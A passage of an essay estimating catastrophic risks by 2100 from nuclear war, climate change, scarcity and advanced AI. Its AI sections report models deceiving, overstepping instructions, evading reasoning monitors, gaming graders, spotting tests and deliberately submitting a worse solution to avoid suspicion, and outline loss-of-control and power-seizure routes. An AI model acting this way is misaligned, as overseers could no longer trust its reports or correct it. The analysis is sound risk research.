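Metaculus offers some help with the next two steps. In March 2023 it gave an 11% chance by 2070 of a "global thermonuclear war", in which two countries each explode at least 50 warheads on foreign soil, or three countries at least ten each. At Clare's rate, the chance of a great-power war over the same period is about 47%. If every such nuclear war began as a great-power war, about 23% of great-power wars would become nuclear wars on this scale. The 11% already includes the chance of war, so multiplying the two would count that chance twice. The middle values below use a lower figure, 15%, for the second and third steps together, because some of the nuclear wars in the forecast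 would be between smaller powers or would mostly spare cities.

The fourth step depends on the dispute over soot, which neither side has settled, so an even chance is a fair estimate. The last two steps rest almost entirely on judgement. The chance of collapse is higher than the 10–30% assumed for climate and scarcity, because the war would also have destroyed the cities of several of the richest countries.

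| Step, given the steps before it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2100 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Nuclear weapons used | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Many cities burn | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Famine kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Civilisation collapses | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| No recovery | 5% | 10% | 30% |

In the middle case, the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.8%. Multiplying this by 0.4 gives a 1.5% chance of collapse, and multiplying that by 0.1 gives a 0.15% chance of permanent collapse. The extinction figures are based on the assumption that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of these famines would eventually kill everyone, with 1 in 1,000 as the middle value.

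| Outcome by 2100 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 0.08% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Civilisational collapse | 0.02% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Permanent collapse | 0.0008% | 0.15% | 4% |
| Extinction | 0.00001% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

The gap between the low and high columns is wider than our uncertainty should be, because each column is right only if every step falls at the same end of its range. The middle column is the most useful. Its 0.15% for permanent collapse is close to Ord's estimate of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century, and within Clare's range of 0.05–2% for lasting damage from war of any kind. It is well above the 0.01% that 80,000 Hours gives for nuclear weapons alone.

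The dispute over soot affects the estimate more than any other. Someone who trusts the Los Alamos simulations might give the famine step a probability of 5%, which would cut the middle estimate for a global catastrophe from 3.8% to about 0.4%. But the estimate could be too low, because the chain leaves out conventional wars larger than any in history and biological weapons, which Clare guesses are at least as dangerous as nuclear ones. The chain also leaves out the effects of a war on how countries develop AI, though it does include wars that climate change or scarcity helps to start, because the rate of onset covers wars from every cause.

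## Adding climate, scarcity and war together

None of the three dangers looks very likely to end civilisation by itself this century. Bach's pessimism is easier to defend if they make one another worse. The ranking claim also depends partly on how they combine, because it is about all three together.

### Three ways risks combine

The simplest method is to treat the dangers as independent and add them up. The table does this using the middle estimates for war and, for climate change and scarcity, the geometric mean of the low and high estimates (the square root of their product), which suits ranges this wide.

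| Outcome by 2100 | Climate change | Scarcity | Great-power war | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 0.8% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Civilisational collapse | 0.13% | 0.06% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Extinction | 0.001% | Below 0.001% | 0.004% | About 0.005% |

Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total risk because it counts a future with two disasters twice. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one global catastrophe is 1 − (0.992 × 0.997 × 0.962), or 4.86%. The error is trivial here but grows with the probabilities. For three independent risks of 40% each, addition gives 120%, while the chance of at least one is 78%.

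War makes up more than three quarters of the total for global catastrophe and nearly nine tenths of the total for collapse. Climate change and scarcity therefore matter to the ranking claim mostly through their effects on war.

Climate change and resource scarcity make war more likely. But the historical rate of great-power war already includes wars caused by droughts, failed harvests and struggles over coal and oil, so the estimated risk of war should rise only if these pressures cause more wars than they did in the past.

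Climate change and scarcity could also make it harder to recover from a war. After a nuclear war, the soot would clear within about a decade, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, so survivors who had adapted their farming to the cold would then have to adapt it to the heat. If a hotter climate and depleted mines raised the chance of never recovering from 10% to 15%, the chance of a permanent collapse by 2100 would rise from 0.15% to about 0.23%, even if war became no more likely.

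### Whether climate change leads to war

The best-known evidence that climate affects human conflict is *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013), which pooled 60 studies of violence, from assaults to civil wars. It included only studies that compared a place with itself at different times, because comparing Nigeria with Norway would confuse the effect of heat with every other difference between the two countries. It also excluded results from analyses that held income constant. If heat causes fighting by ruining farmers, a researcher who holds income constant removes the effect she is trying to measure.

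They found that when the weather became hotter or the rainfall more extreme by one standard deviation, violence between individuals rose by a median of 4% across the studies and conflict between groups by a median of 14%. A standard deviation measures how much the weather in a place normally varies. For temperature in a typical African country, it is about 0.4°C over a year, and the researchers expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) gives the 14% as the effect of 1°C of warming, which in much of Africa would be far more than one standard deviation.

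Koubi was also one of the 26 researchers who criticised the 2013 analysis in *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014). They found three faults. The studies it combined overlapped, since 19 of the 22 on modern group conflict included African countries, so the result looked more precise than it was. The studies also covered events as different as land invasions, urban riots and civil wars, which may not have a common cause. And the analysis used only one measure of climate from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. When the critics limited the analysis to civil conflict, included all the main climate measures and looked at the weather one period before the fighting, the median effect fell to 3.5%, with a range wide enough to include large effects in either direction.

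The original team replied in *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2014) that the critics had misclassified studies and made coding errors, and that correcting these restored the original result. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Vestby (2014) conceded little beyond one minor coding error.

The gap has since narrowed, mostly because the original team's estimate has come down. *Climate change and conflict*, by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, reports a newer analysis of 80 studies, which implies 4.9–9.8% more group conflict by 2050. That is about 2.5% for each of the two to four standard deviations of warming. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, a presentation of the same research by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), gives a median of 5%. Both figures are much closer to the critics' 3.5% than to 14%.

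All of these estimates use short spells of unusual weather to predict the effects of decades of warming. IGC's *Does climate change cause conflict* points out that people may adapt to slow change, or that repeated shocks may wear them down. Burke and colleagues find that studies covering longer periods tend to show larger effects, which is some evidence that repeated shocks wear people down.

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 11 leading researchers in this divided field, including both Burke and Buhaug. Each interview lasted six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days of discussion. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Out of 16 causes, they ranked climate low in influence and first in uncertainty. They judged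 that poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting all mattered much more.

On average, the experts thought that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C, assuming societies stayed as they are now. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

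The main problem with using this evidence for the ranking claim is that nearly all of it concerns civil wars, riots and local clashes. Mach and colleagues excluded wars between countries because different kinds of violence have such different causes. A farmer whose crop has failed has less to lose by joining a rebel group, but that does little to explain why an American president or a Chinese general secretary would go to war over Taiwan. Koubi cites a study in which 1°C of warming raised the likelihood of conflict by 54% where farmers and herders share land, but by only 17% elsewhere. Burke and colleagues find that within sub-Saharan Africa, heat has a far smaller effect on conflict in richer countries. If that pattern holds more widely, the great powers should be among the countries least affected.

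There is a little evidence about disputes between states. *Trends and Triggers Redux* examines threats and uses of force between pairs of countries. Pairs with less rain on average, or more variable rain, were more likely to begin a dispute. But when both countries were unusually dry in the same year, a dispute was less likely. Governments coping with a drought at home may have less money and attention for a dispute abroad.

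### Whether scarcity leads to war

Hassabis's view that scarcity is a major source of conflict has a long academic history. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon set out one of its most influential versions. He compared a renewable resource such as farmland to a pie. Damage to the land shrinks the pie, population growth cuts it into smaller slices, and inequality gives some groups much bigger slices than others. He proposed that the resulting scarcity could cause violence by setting states against each other over a resource, driving migrants into the territory of other ethnic groups, or making people poorer while weakening the institutions that keep order.

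His account of the Senegal River shows how this can work. In the 1970s, drought and the prospect of food shortages led governments in the region to plan two dams. The land the dams would irrigate became more valuable, so Mauritania's elite, who were mostly white Moors, rewrote the law to take it from black farmers. In 1989 Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers, and riots broke out in both countries. Several hundred people died, Mauritania expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens, and the two states came close to war.

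Homer-Dixon's team chose cases that already seemed to link scarcity with violence. These cases can show that scarcity sometimes contributes to a war, but not how often, because they exclude places where people ran short of land or water and remained at peace. Homer-Dixon also expected the violence to be mostly "sub-national, persistent, and diffuse", which does not describe a war between great powers.

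Rivers allow a fairer test, because researchers have recorded cooperation as well as disputes. *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends* (Turgul, McCracken and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 67% of dealings between countries over shared water since the 1940s have been cooperative. Countries have signed more than 650 agreements on shared water since 1948, and no modern war between states has begun over water. Aaron Wolf, a co-author, told a Wilson Center audience that, to his surprise, dry regions were the most cooperative; people who are short of water have to build institutions to manage it.

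This record is reassuring but not conclusive. Water disputes have increased slightly since 2000, and countries are signing fewer new agreements. Some of the cooperation is also unequal, since a strong state such as India can get terms on the Ganges that weaker neighbours have to accept. In such cases, there may have been no war only because the neighbours could not win one. China and India are more evenly matched, and in 2025 China began building an enormous dam on the river that becomes the Brahmaputra in India.

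Scarcity has helped to start at least one great-power war, though the shortage was of oil and had political causes. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan had enough in storage for less than two years of fighting. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while they still could, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. But the embargo was a response to Japanese conquests, so a lack of oil was not the war's only cause. In 2026, by contrast, war caused the Hormuz shortage.

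More of a resource can also raise the risk of conflict. Koubi notes that cattle raids in parts of the Sahel increase in wet years, when the animals are healthier and the pasture is richer. Melting ice is opening up oil, gas and minerals in the Arctic, and Russia and Norway, a NATO member, both have strong reasons to secure them.

### How much more likely a great-power war becomes

Clare's one-in-three chance of a great-power war within 30 years corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.35% a year. That leaves a two-thirds chance of 30 years without such a war. If climate change and scarcity multiply the hazard by m, the chance of war becomes:

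P = 1 − (2/3)^m

The last column of the table uses the middle estimates for nuclear war, in which 7.5% of great-power wars lead to a famine that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Increase in the hazard | Hazard per year | War within 30 years | Global catastrophe from that war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 33% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.42% | 35% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.62% | 39% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2.03% | 46% | 3.4% |
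| 100% | 2.70% | 56% | 4.2% |

Doubling the hazard less than doubles the chance of war, because some of the extra wars occur in futures that would have had a war anyway.

If the newer estimate for group conflict, an increase of 4.9–9.8% by 2050, applied in full to the great powers, the chance of war would rise to 35–36%. A 20% increase is therefore already generous. Even the 2013 estimate of 14% per standard deviation, with four standard deviations of warming, would raise the hazard by only 56% and the chance of war to about 47%.

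For the hazard to double, climate change and scarcity would have to start as many additional great-power wars as all existing causes combined. That might take a shortage that a great power could not solve by trade or substitution, as Japan's leaders believed they faced in 1941, or climate damage that broke up a nuclear-armed state and drew its neighbours into the fighting. The danger would also have to last, because a crisis that tripled the hazard for two years out of 30 would raise the average hazard by only 13%, and the chance of war to about 37%.

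Climate change might do more harm by making a war deadlier than by making one more likely. If poor harvests had already run down the world's grain stocks, the chance that smoke from a nuclear war would cause a mass famine might be 60% instead of 50%. Even with no change in the hazard, that would raise the 30-year chance of a global catastrophe from 2.5% to 3.0%, a slightly larger rise than a 20% increase in the hazard would cause.

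### When several crises interact

Real crises are more complicated than the one-way effects described so far, from climate or scarcity to war. In *Global Polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues tried to describe how crises in different global systems, such as food, energy and security, become entangled. They distinguish slow stresses, which weaken a system over years, from the sudden triggers that push it into crisis. For example, heavy dependence on one sea route for gas and fertiliser is a stress, and a war that closes the route is a trigger.

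Crises in different systems can become connected in three ways. The systems may share a stress, as when warming harms both crops and power supplies. One crisis may set off another, as when a war cuts off fertiliser and so raises food prices. The effects may also form a loop, as when high food prices lead a government to ban exports, which raises prices further and leads more governments to ban exports.

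Studying these dangers together can reveal routes to disaster that studying each one separately would miss, but it does not show how likely those routes are. Many warnings about connected risks have the same limitation. According to Planetary Security Initiative's *Global Challenges Foundation’s (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* (2026), the foundation expects ecosystem collapse to undermine food, water, health and political stability. That may be right, but it does not provide a probability that could be used to calculate the combined risk.

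The combined risk is hard to estimate partly because there are so many possible links between dangers. Three dangers have six, counting each direction separately, and ten systems have 90. There have been too few global crises to measure most of these links.

Researchers can sometimes measure one feedback loop if they have decades of data from many countries. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examines how fighting slows economic growth and how slow growth leads to fighting. It estimates that warming on a high emissions path would raise the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 13 points. About 82% of this increase comes from the interaction between conflict and growth, which an analyst would miss by studying the two separately. However, the result concerns poor countries,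 not great powers.

Connections between crises do not always raise the total risk. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent but only 10% if they always happen together, although the bad futures are then much worse. The total rises only if each crisis also makes the other more likely than it was before. The claim that the world's crises are connected could mean either that they tend to happen together or that they make each other more likely.

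### Risks that belong to both sides

Some risk belongs both to AI and to the threats it is being ranked against. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how rivalry between states over AI could weaken international cooperation, discourage safety precautions and make fighting more likely. A government that fears losing the race might use a powerful system before anyone has tested it properly. If that system then escaped control, analysts could reasonably blame either AI or the rivalry.

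AI could also make nuclear war more likely. A country deters attack partly by hiding some of its missiles, on submarines for example, so that they would survive a first strike. If a rival could use AI to find them, the country's leaders might feel they had to use their weapons or lose them. They might also attack because they expected AI to give the rival a permanent advantage within a few years. Clare worries about the same commitment problem, but on a much longer timetable.

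Ord's estimates suggest that the risk from great-power war could overlap heavily with other risks. In *The Precipice* he put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that roughly a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. He gave nuclear war itself only 0.1%, so most of the risk from great-power war must come through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI that governments build in haste. Adding his 1.7 points for war to his one in ten for AI would therefore count some of the same risk twice.

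A hypothetical example shows how much the method of counting risks can matter. Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of this century, of which 80 end in ruin. Great-power war causes 20 of these without AI playing any part, and AI causes 30 without rivalry between states playing any part. The other 30 require both rivalry and AI, so removing either one would have prevented the ruin.

| Where the 30 shared disasters go | Great-power war | AI |
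|---|---|---|
| With war | 50 | 30 |
| With AI | 20 | 60 |
| With both | 50 | 60 |

An analyst can make either side look worse by counting the shared disasters only on that side. Counting them on both sides treats the two alike, and the ranking then depends on the disasters that each side causes alone. But the two figures then add up to 110, although only 80 of the futures end in ruin, so their sum can't be used as the total.

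The rule for the acceptance claim is clearer. None of the 30 shared disasters would happen if nobody built AI, so they count in full towards the risk of building it. In the example, building AI raises the number of ruined futures from 20 to 80.

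## Estimating the risk from advanced AI

Advanced AI could end civilisation, or damage it permanently, in three main ways. People could lose control of the AI, someone could use it to kill enormous numbers of people, or a small group could use it to take power and never give it up. As with nuclear war, several things have to go wrong in each case, so an estimate has to consider each of them in turn.

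### Losing control

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well rather than writing its goals directly, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they wanted. The philosopher David Thorstad gives some small examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

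Such mistakes are harmless in agents that can do very little. The worry is about systems that can plan. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so systems with very different goals might all seek these things. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. For it to lead to catastrophe, all of these conditions must hold:

1. Someone builds AI that can carry out long plans and outdo people at work that brings power, such as hacking, research or persuasion.
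2. Its goals differ from what its makers intended, in a way that gives it a reason to take power from people.
3. Tests and monitoring miss the problem, or the developers use the system anyway.
4. The system, or many copies of it, gains power faster than people can respond.
5. People never regain control.

A permanent loss of control to an AI would be an existential catastrophe on most views, even if nobody died. It would cause extinction only if the AI also killed everyone, deliberately or as a side effect of using the land and energy that people need to live.

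### Using AI to kill

The most common example of catastrophic misuse is an engineered disease. For that to happen:

1. A person or group wants to kill indiscriminately and has the means to try.
2. AI provides skills that they lack and could not easily hire.
3. They get past the safeguards on the model, or use one that has none.
4. They make and release the pathogen without a fatal mistake and before the police find them.
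5. It spreads faster than vaccines, treatments and quarantine can stop it.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo met the first condition in the early 1990s. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. A capable AI might have pointed out the error. The AI could not have done the laboratory work, though robots may make that less of an obstacle in future.

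Companies can limit misuse by controlling who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. This approach fails for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove the safeguards.

The last condition is also hard to meet. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3% of humanity. A global catastrophe would have to kill more than three times that share. To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote islands and Antarctic research stations.

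### Taking power for good

Dictators have always depended on other people. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this check on power if it could do the work of soldiers, police and officials. A lasting seizure of power would require that:

1. AI can replace most of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.
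2. A small group controls that AI, either openly or through hidden instructions that make it loyal to them.
3. Rivals at home and abroad have nothing comparable, or act too late.
4. The new regime survives the deaths of its founders and every later revolt.

The fourth condition would make this an existential catastrophe rather than an ordinary tyranny. Past dictatorships have ended through wars, uprisings and succession disputes. A regime with automated surveillance and an automated army might outlast all of these, but nobody can test that in advance. Such a regime might also kill relatively few people, in which case it would not appear in a count of deaths.

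### Carlsmith's calculation

The best-known estimate of the probability of losing control of AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It considers AI that outperforms the best humans at powerful kinds of work, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with power over people. Carlsmith divided the risk into six premises about the period to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table each change two of his probabilities.

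| Premise, given those before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | More confident about capability | Less worried about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 95% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 20% |
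| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.4% |

The two premises about capability and incentives already had fairly high probabilities, so treating both as certain would raise the total to only 9.9%. Lowering the two about alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what its makers intend, cuts the total by more than 90%. Among people who agree that powerful AI is coming, most of the remaining disagreement is about alignment and whether humans could recover from a failure.

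Carlsmith warned against trusting the result too much. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. For example, six premises at 90% each give only 53%. It is also hard to estimate a late premise while fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises and got about 5% again (65% × 35% × 20%), but he had chosen the new numbers to fit the old ones. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

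Carlsmith's figure also leaves out some of the danger. AI might take power even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built it out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also deliberately excluded cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, so the risks from misuse and coups have to be added separately.

### Evidence on capability in 2026

Carlsmith's estimate of 65% for the first premise now looks too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-open problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

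Mathematics is a favourable test for AI because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. An AI planning to outwit a government would get no such feedback. Success at mathematics therefore shows that AI can reason better than most experts, but not that it can gain power when people resist.

AI's work in the laboratories that build it matters more directly, because AI that improves AI could leave people little time to notice and correct a failure. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, but it is still weaker at coming up with the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

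### Evidence on alignment in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions while pursuing a task.

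The episode shows that alignment does not reliably improve as models become more capable, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to get it right. But ordinary testing found the problem and the developer held the model back, which is the kind of outcome Carlsmith hoped for. The episode doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had gaining power as a goal, or how many problems the tests would miss in a model better at hiding them. Jackson objects that a private company should not be the one making such decisions. This also matters for the risk, since a less careful company might have released the same model.

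Campus Technology reports that GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier, had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Part of that improvement depends on how well the monitoring works. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, although mostly when testers told them to.

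Some of the most worrying evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The paper tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score from its grader, the automated process that marks its work in training. The two usually coincide, so watching the model is not enough to tell them apart. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference between the copies' behaviour had to come from those beliefs.

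Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

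More training had made the model much more sensitive to what the grader appeared to want. This makes good test results less reassuring, because a model that seeks approval will behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists some AI systems' ability to tell whether they are in training or in use as a precondition of the danger. Højmark and colleagues found that some models already recognised the experiment as a test and chose their answers accordingly.

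The results do not show that a finished product would behave this way. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Seeking a grader's approval is also different from seeking power. A model that pursued only high marks might stay obedient as long as people were marking it, but it might have no reason to behave well once they stopped, or it might try to take control of the marking.

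Anthropic has more encouraging results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting well. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test raised their scores on it but did not improve their results in separate audits. So good behaviour can carry over to new situations if the training teaches the right thing. Nobody knows whether it would carry over to a system much more capable than its trainers, with a real opportunity to take power.

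Taken together, these findings support a middling figure for the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith's 40% still seems reasonable.

### Whether capable AI would seek power

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe from advanced AI depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence that nobody has properly defended. The weakest of the three versions he distinguishes is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument requires, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

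Evidence that power would help an AI system achieve many goals does not establish that the system would disempower humans to get it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system would have to be almost indifferent to human beings to find disempowering them acceptable. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

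Thorstad accepts that training can give AI the wrong goals, but argues that the known examples mostly involve very simple agents and that modern language models understand human morality quite well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

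He also criticises mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seem to show that most goals favour staying switched on. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or move on to one of three other states, where it will remain. If its preferences among the four are shuffled at random, shutting down comes out best only a quarter of the time. Thorstad has three objections:

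- Avoiding shutdown is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. It explains why a hostile system would be hard to stop, not why it would be hostile.
- The same reasoning suggests an absurdly easy solution. Replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 100 connected states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. Now 100 of the 103 possible favourites are in Dreamland, so most agents should choose to go there and stay. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour.
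- Training does not shuffle preferences at random. A man who helps an old lady across the road could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, but that doesn't mean he came close to doing so.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that mathematics alone can show AI will probably seek power, but they don't show that it won't. An agent whose goals come from a flawed training process might still seek power for reasons unrelated to counting states.

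Thorstad's case about language models is weaker, because understanding morality is evidently not enough to make a model act on it. Much of his argument predates the evidence of 2026; an earlier version, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, was available by late 2024. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify what a good person would say. The late version of o3 often broke its promise even when it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning, so it understood what its developers wanted and did something else. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the answers to a problem without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

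Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Thorstad suggests, since only some systems, not most, need to seek power on a large scale. If companies run millions of copies of a model, a rare failure could still happen many times. The rogue copies would have to defeat both people and all the well-behaved AI, which is a good reason to assign lower probabilities to the later premises but not to dismiss them.

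Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune and an army give different kinds of power, and which is greater depends on the agent's goals. But the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, it predicts less about today's models than about the ones that could do the most harm.

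*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a systematic review that found many cases of AI exploiting badly specified goals, but no clear case of AI deliberately seeking power in the full sense. It suggests this is probably because systems are not yet sophisticated enough. That was a fair explanation for the models of a few years ago, but it becomes less convincing with each more capable generation that doesn't seek power, provided people would notice if it did.

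### Why there is no base rate

An estimate of the risk of great-power war can start from the historical rate of about two such wars a century. Nobody has built superintelligent AI, so there is no record of how often it ends in disaster. Analysts have to base their estimates on the record of something else, and the result depends largely on what they choose.

One way to estimate the risk is to treat advanced AI as one more new technology. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that an event will happen in the next trial at (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of times it has happened in n past trials. If none of 100 major technologies has destroyed civilisation, the rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. With 1,000 technologies it gives about 0.1%, and if no past technology is similar enough to count, it gives 50%. The rule is sound, but nobody can say how many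 past technologies should count as trials.

Others compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, noting that many animals fared badly alongside early humans. Carlsmith thinks this is suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape AI as they build it, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

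Without a base rate, an estimate of the risk from advanced AI should depend more on the conditions themselves and have a wider range. Some people argue from the lack of a record that the risk is science fiction and deserves a number near zero, and others that anything so unprecedented must be extremely dangerous, but the lack of a record supports neither conclusion.

### Estimates for 2100

The table gives estimates of each condition for all three routes. For losing control, the middle column uses Carlsmith's premises with two changes. The capability and incentive premises rise to 95%, and the chance that unsafe systems seek power on a large scale falls from 65% to 50%, because Thorstad has weakened the theoretical reasons to expect it. Extending the date from 2070 to 2100 makes little further difference because the capability and incentive premises are already so high. The figures for misuse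 and for taking power are based almost entirely on judgement.

| Route | Condition, given those before it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | Such AI becomes possible | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| | Strong incentives to build it | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| | Safe versions much harder to build | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| | Some systems seek power on a large scale | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| | Humanity permanently loses power | 10% | 40% | 60% |
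| | That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Misuse | A group tries to cause mass death with AI's help | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| | It releases a dangerous pathogen | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| | The disease kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Taking power | A few people control AI that can replace soldiers and officials | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| | They use it to dominate the world | 5% | 20% | 30% |
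| | Their rule is permanent | 10% | 25% | 40% |

In the middle column, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 6.9% from losing control of AI and 1% from a lasting seizure of power. The chance of a global catastrophe from misuse is 1%.

Converting these into the outcomes used for climate change and war requires more assumptions. Of the catastrophes in which people lose control of AI, 30%, 50% or 80% kill at least a tenth of humanity and bring down civilisation, and 5%, 25% or 60% kill everyone. After a catastrophic engineered disease, the chance of collapse is 10%, 20% or 30%, and the chance of extinction is 0.1%, 1% or 5%. A collapse caused by such a disease is as likely to be permanent as one caused by a nuclear war. A seizure of power counts only as an existential catastrophe.

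| Outcome by 2100 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 0.09% | 4.4% | 32% |
| Civilisational collapse | 0.05% | 3.6% | 27% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.2% | 7.8% | 36% |
| Extinction | 0.008% | 1.7% | 19% |

Existential catastrophe is more likely than global catastrophe here because people could lose control of their future without dying in large numbers. The figures include disasters that rivalry between states helps cause, but not nuclear wars that AI makes more likely.

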